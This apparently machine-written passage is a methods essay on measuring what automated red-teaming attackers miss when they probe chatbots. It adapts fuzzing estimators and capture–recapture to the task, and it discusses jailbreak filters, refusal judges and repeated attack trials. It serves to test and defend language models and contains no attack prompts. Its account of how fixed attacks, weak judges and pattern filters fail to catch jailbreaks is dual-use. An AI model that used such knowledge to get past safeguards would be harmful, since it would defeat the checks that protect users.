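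The formula assumes that every success comes from the same distribution, but most attackers learn from their results. When AFL saved the file with the right first JPEG byte, valid images became far more likely, and a count based on earlier inputs could not reflect that change. Böhme nevertheless found the estimates reasonably accurate in 2018 tests on AFL. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer uses feedback, so an engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early.

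Corrections for this problem are still rough. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested estimators meant for fuzzers that use feedback. One was at least 100 times too low on all eight programs, and the paper's own estimator was about 30 times too high on average. A simpler option for someone testing a chatbot is to freeze the attacker's weights, library and seeds, draw a new sample of attacks, and use only that sample for the estimate. The estimate then applies to the attacker as it was when frozen.

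Lee and Böhme also correct an error that occurs when one test reveals several pieces of code. In their invented example, four pieces have appeared exactly once after 99 runs. The 100th run takes a long, rare path and raises that count to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.2, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs without feedback, this reduced the median error to a fifth of Good–Turing's.

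A long conversation with a chatbot can reveal several failures, so the tester should count conversations instead of failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* gives an upper limit for such cases that remains valid however often the tester checks it, so a team can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough.

### Comparing two attackers

A second attacker gives some information about what the first one misses. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture–recapture. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, with m in both, the total is about

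n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one attacker finds 40 kinds of failure in a target and another finds 30, with 12 in both. The first attacker found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all kinds, there are about 100 in total. Together the attackers found 58, so about 42 remain. Because the overlap is only 12, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from roughly 65 to 130.

The method assumes that one attacker is no more likely to find a failure if the other has found it. Language models tend to share their most common ideas, so this assumption usually fails. Suppose a target has 100 kinds of failure, and each attacker has a 70% chance of finding each of 50 familiar kinds and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 unfamiliar ones. On average, each attacker finds 40 kinds, 25 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of 40 × 40 / 25, or 64, instead of 100. The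 attackers have found 55 kinds between them, so the tester would think they had missed nine, when they had missed 45.

Kinds of failure that neither attacker can produce don't affect the estimate. If the target had another 100 of them, the formula would still give 64.

Other errors make the estimated total too high. Attackers that specialise in different topics share too few finds, and inconsistent labels hide some of the finds they do share. If a labeller misses four of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing because the samples aren't independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause.

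That is a good reason not to publish a precise total, but a large estimate is still a useful warning. For two similar models with carefully matched labels, the estimate is best read as a rough lower bound. Comparing a model with human testers is better than comparing two models, because a model's habits differ more from a human's than from another model's.

### Testing against known failures

These estimates can't reveal what every attacker misses. To measure that, the tester needs known failures that are hidden from the attacker. Fuzzing benchmarks provide these, with planted bugs in LAVA-M and old bugs in MAGMA. A fuzzer that finds 15 of 20 such bugs has a 25% miss rate on those bugs.

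Estimating what remains is difficult because the known bugs may not resemble the unknown ones. Gopinath and colleagues point out that people plant the kinds of bug they can imagine, and that tools plant only the kinds they support. Old bugs are a biased sample too, because someone was able to find them. Developers run AFL before they release software, so the bugs left for a later benchmark tend to be ones that AFL misses, which puts it at a disadvantage against fuzzers that work differently. Fuzzer designers may also tune their tools to a popular benchmark.

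*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) examined 18,794 issues from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, in projects that also had a publicly listed vulnerability of known type. Only 9.2% of the issues matched the type of a listed vulnerability in the same project. A benchmark built from fuzzer findings would therefore poorly represent many of the vulnerabilities that people report.

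For a chatbot attacker, the closest equivalent is to withhold known attack families, using the procedure described in the section on seeds for removing one family. Suppose the tester does this with ten families that work against the target, and the attacker rediscovers six.

This result suggests that, with this budget and target, the attacker recovers roughly 60% of families like these ten. Ten is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. Even recovering all ten would only show that the rate is above about 74%.

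The 60% result may be higher than the share of all weaknesses the attacker finds, since the model may remember known families from its training. If the search found 30 families in total, dividing by 0.6 gives an estimated total of 50. This is capture–recapture with the list of known families as the first catch, and it has the same bias, so the true total is probably higher.

The four misses are more useful than the percentage. Each is a strategy that works on the target but that the attacker failed to find, so a report that the target has no further weaknesses would be false. Repeating the search several times shows whether the attacker sometimes finds these strategies or never does. If it never finds one, the builder should check whether the operator can write attacks of that kind on request. If the operator can, adding the strategy to the library may be enough.

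### Attacks prepared in advance

Many tests replay a stored set of attacks, which is cheap and easy to repeat. In *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, Maiorano (2026) explains what such a test leaves out. Maiorano removed a filter that blocked nine patterns of well-known jailbreak wording and measured how many attacks Gemini 2.5 Flash refused without it. The attacks were 45 originals and their variants, all written before the test. The language-model attacker PAIR generated some of the variants, but it was given replies from a stand-in with no defences, so it could not adapt its attacks to Gemini's refusals.

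An attacker that could respond to Gemini's refusals might have found more successful attacks. Maiorano therefore treats the attack success rate as a lower bound and the share of blocked attacks as an upper bound. The success rates of fixed attacks and an adaptive search can differ greatly, as they did when Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign with both.

The lower bound holds only if the judge is right. Maiorano's main judge looked for standard refusal phrases and found none, so it counted every attack as a success. A language model judge classified 56% to 100% of the PAIR variants as blocked by Gemini, depending on the type of threat. Part of the difference may come from the attacks, because the published comparison used the phrase-matching judge for the paraphrases and the language model judge for the PAIR variants. The language model judge was also Gemini, so it may have been biased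 toward its own replies. Still, the 100% success rate can't serve as a lower bound if the judge missed refusals, because it would have counted failed attacks as successes.

### Repeating each attack

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one try is weak evidence of how well an attack works. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and measured each one's success rate by running it 50 times against a target that also used GPT-4o. Many of the rates were close to zero, but a smaller group of attacks succeeded often.

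The average of these rates estimates the same quantity as the ordinary success rate, but attackers with the same average can differ greatly. Suppose every attack by attacker X works 20% of the time, while a fifth of attacker Y's attacks always work and the rest never do. Both have a success rate of 20%. With ten tries per attack, 89% of X's attacks succeed at least once, compared with 20% of Y's.

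Repeated tries also matter after a fix. An attack with a 20% success rate fails on a single rerun 80% of the time even if the fix did nothing. It has to fail 14 times in a row before the tester can conclude, at 95% confidence, that its rate has fallen below 20%.

Trying 384 attacks 50 times each takes 19,200 runs. A tester looking for new kinds of failure would do better to use those runs on 19,200 different attacks. A sensible compromise is to try every attack once, then repeat a random sample of both successes and failures. The sample has to include failures because an attack that works 10% of the time will usually fail on its first try.

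### What to report

A success rate is hard to interpret without the information below. If a report has room for only one other result, the best choice is the recovery of known failures, because it is the only one of these results that can reveal working attacks the operator never produces.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Operators | Exact models, instructions and settings, or the fuzzer's list of edits; for a language model, the number of structures it reached in the chain test without selection |
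| Seeds | Starting inputs, dictionary or strategy library, and anything kept from earlier runs; whether the attacks adapted to this target |
| Budget | Attempts, queries to the target, separate runs, tries per attack, and the rule for stopping |
| Refusals | Requests, refusals, off-goal attempts and real attacks for each topic, with untested topics marked |
| Judge | Error rates on successes and failures that a person has checked |
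| Variety | The rule for counting two attacks as the same, the number of kinds found, the effective number, and how many appeared once |
| Recovery of known failures | The families or bugs withheld, how many the attacker found in each run, and the names of those it missed |
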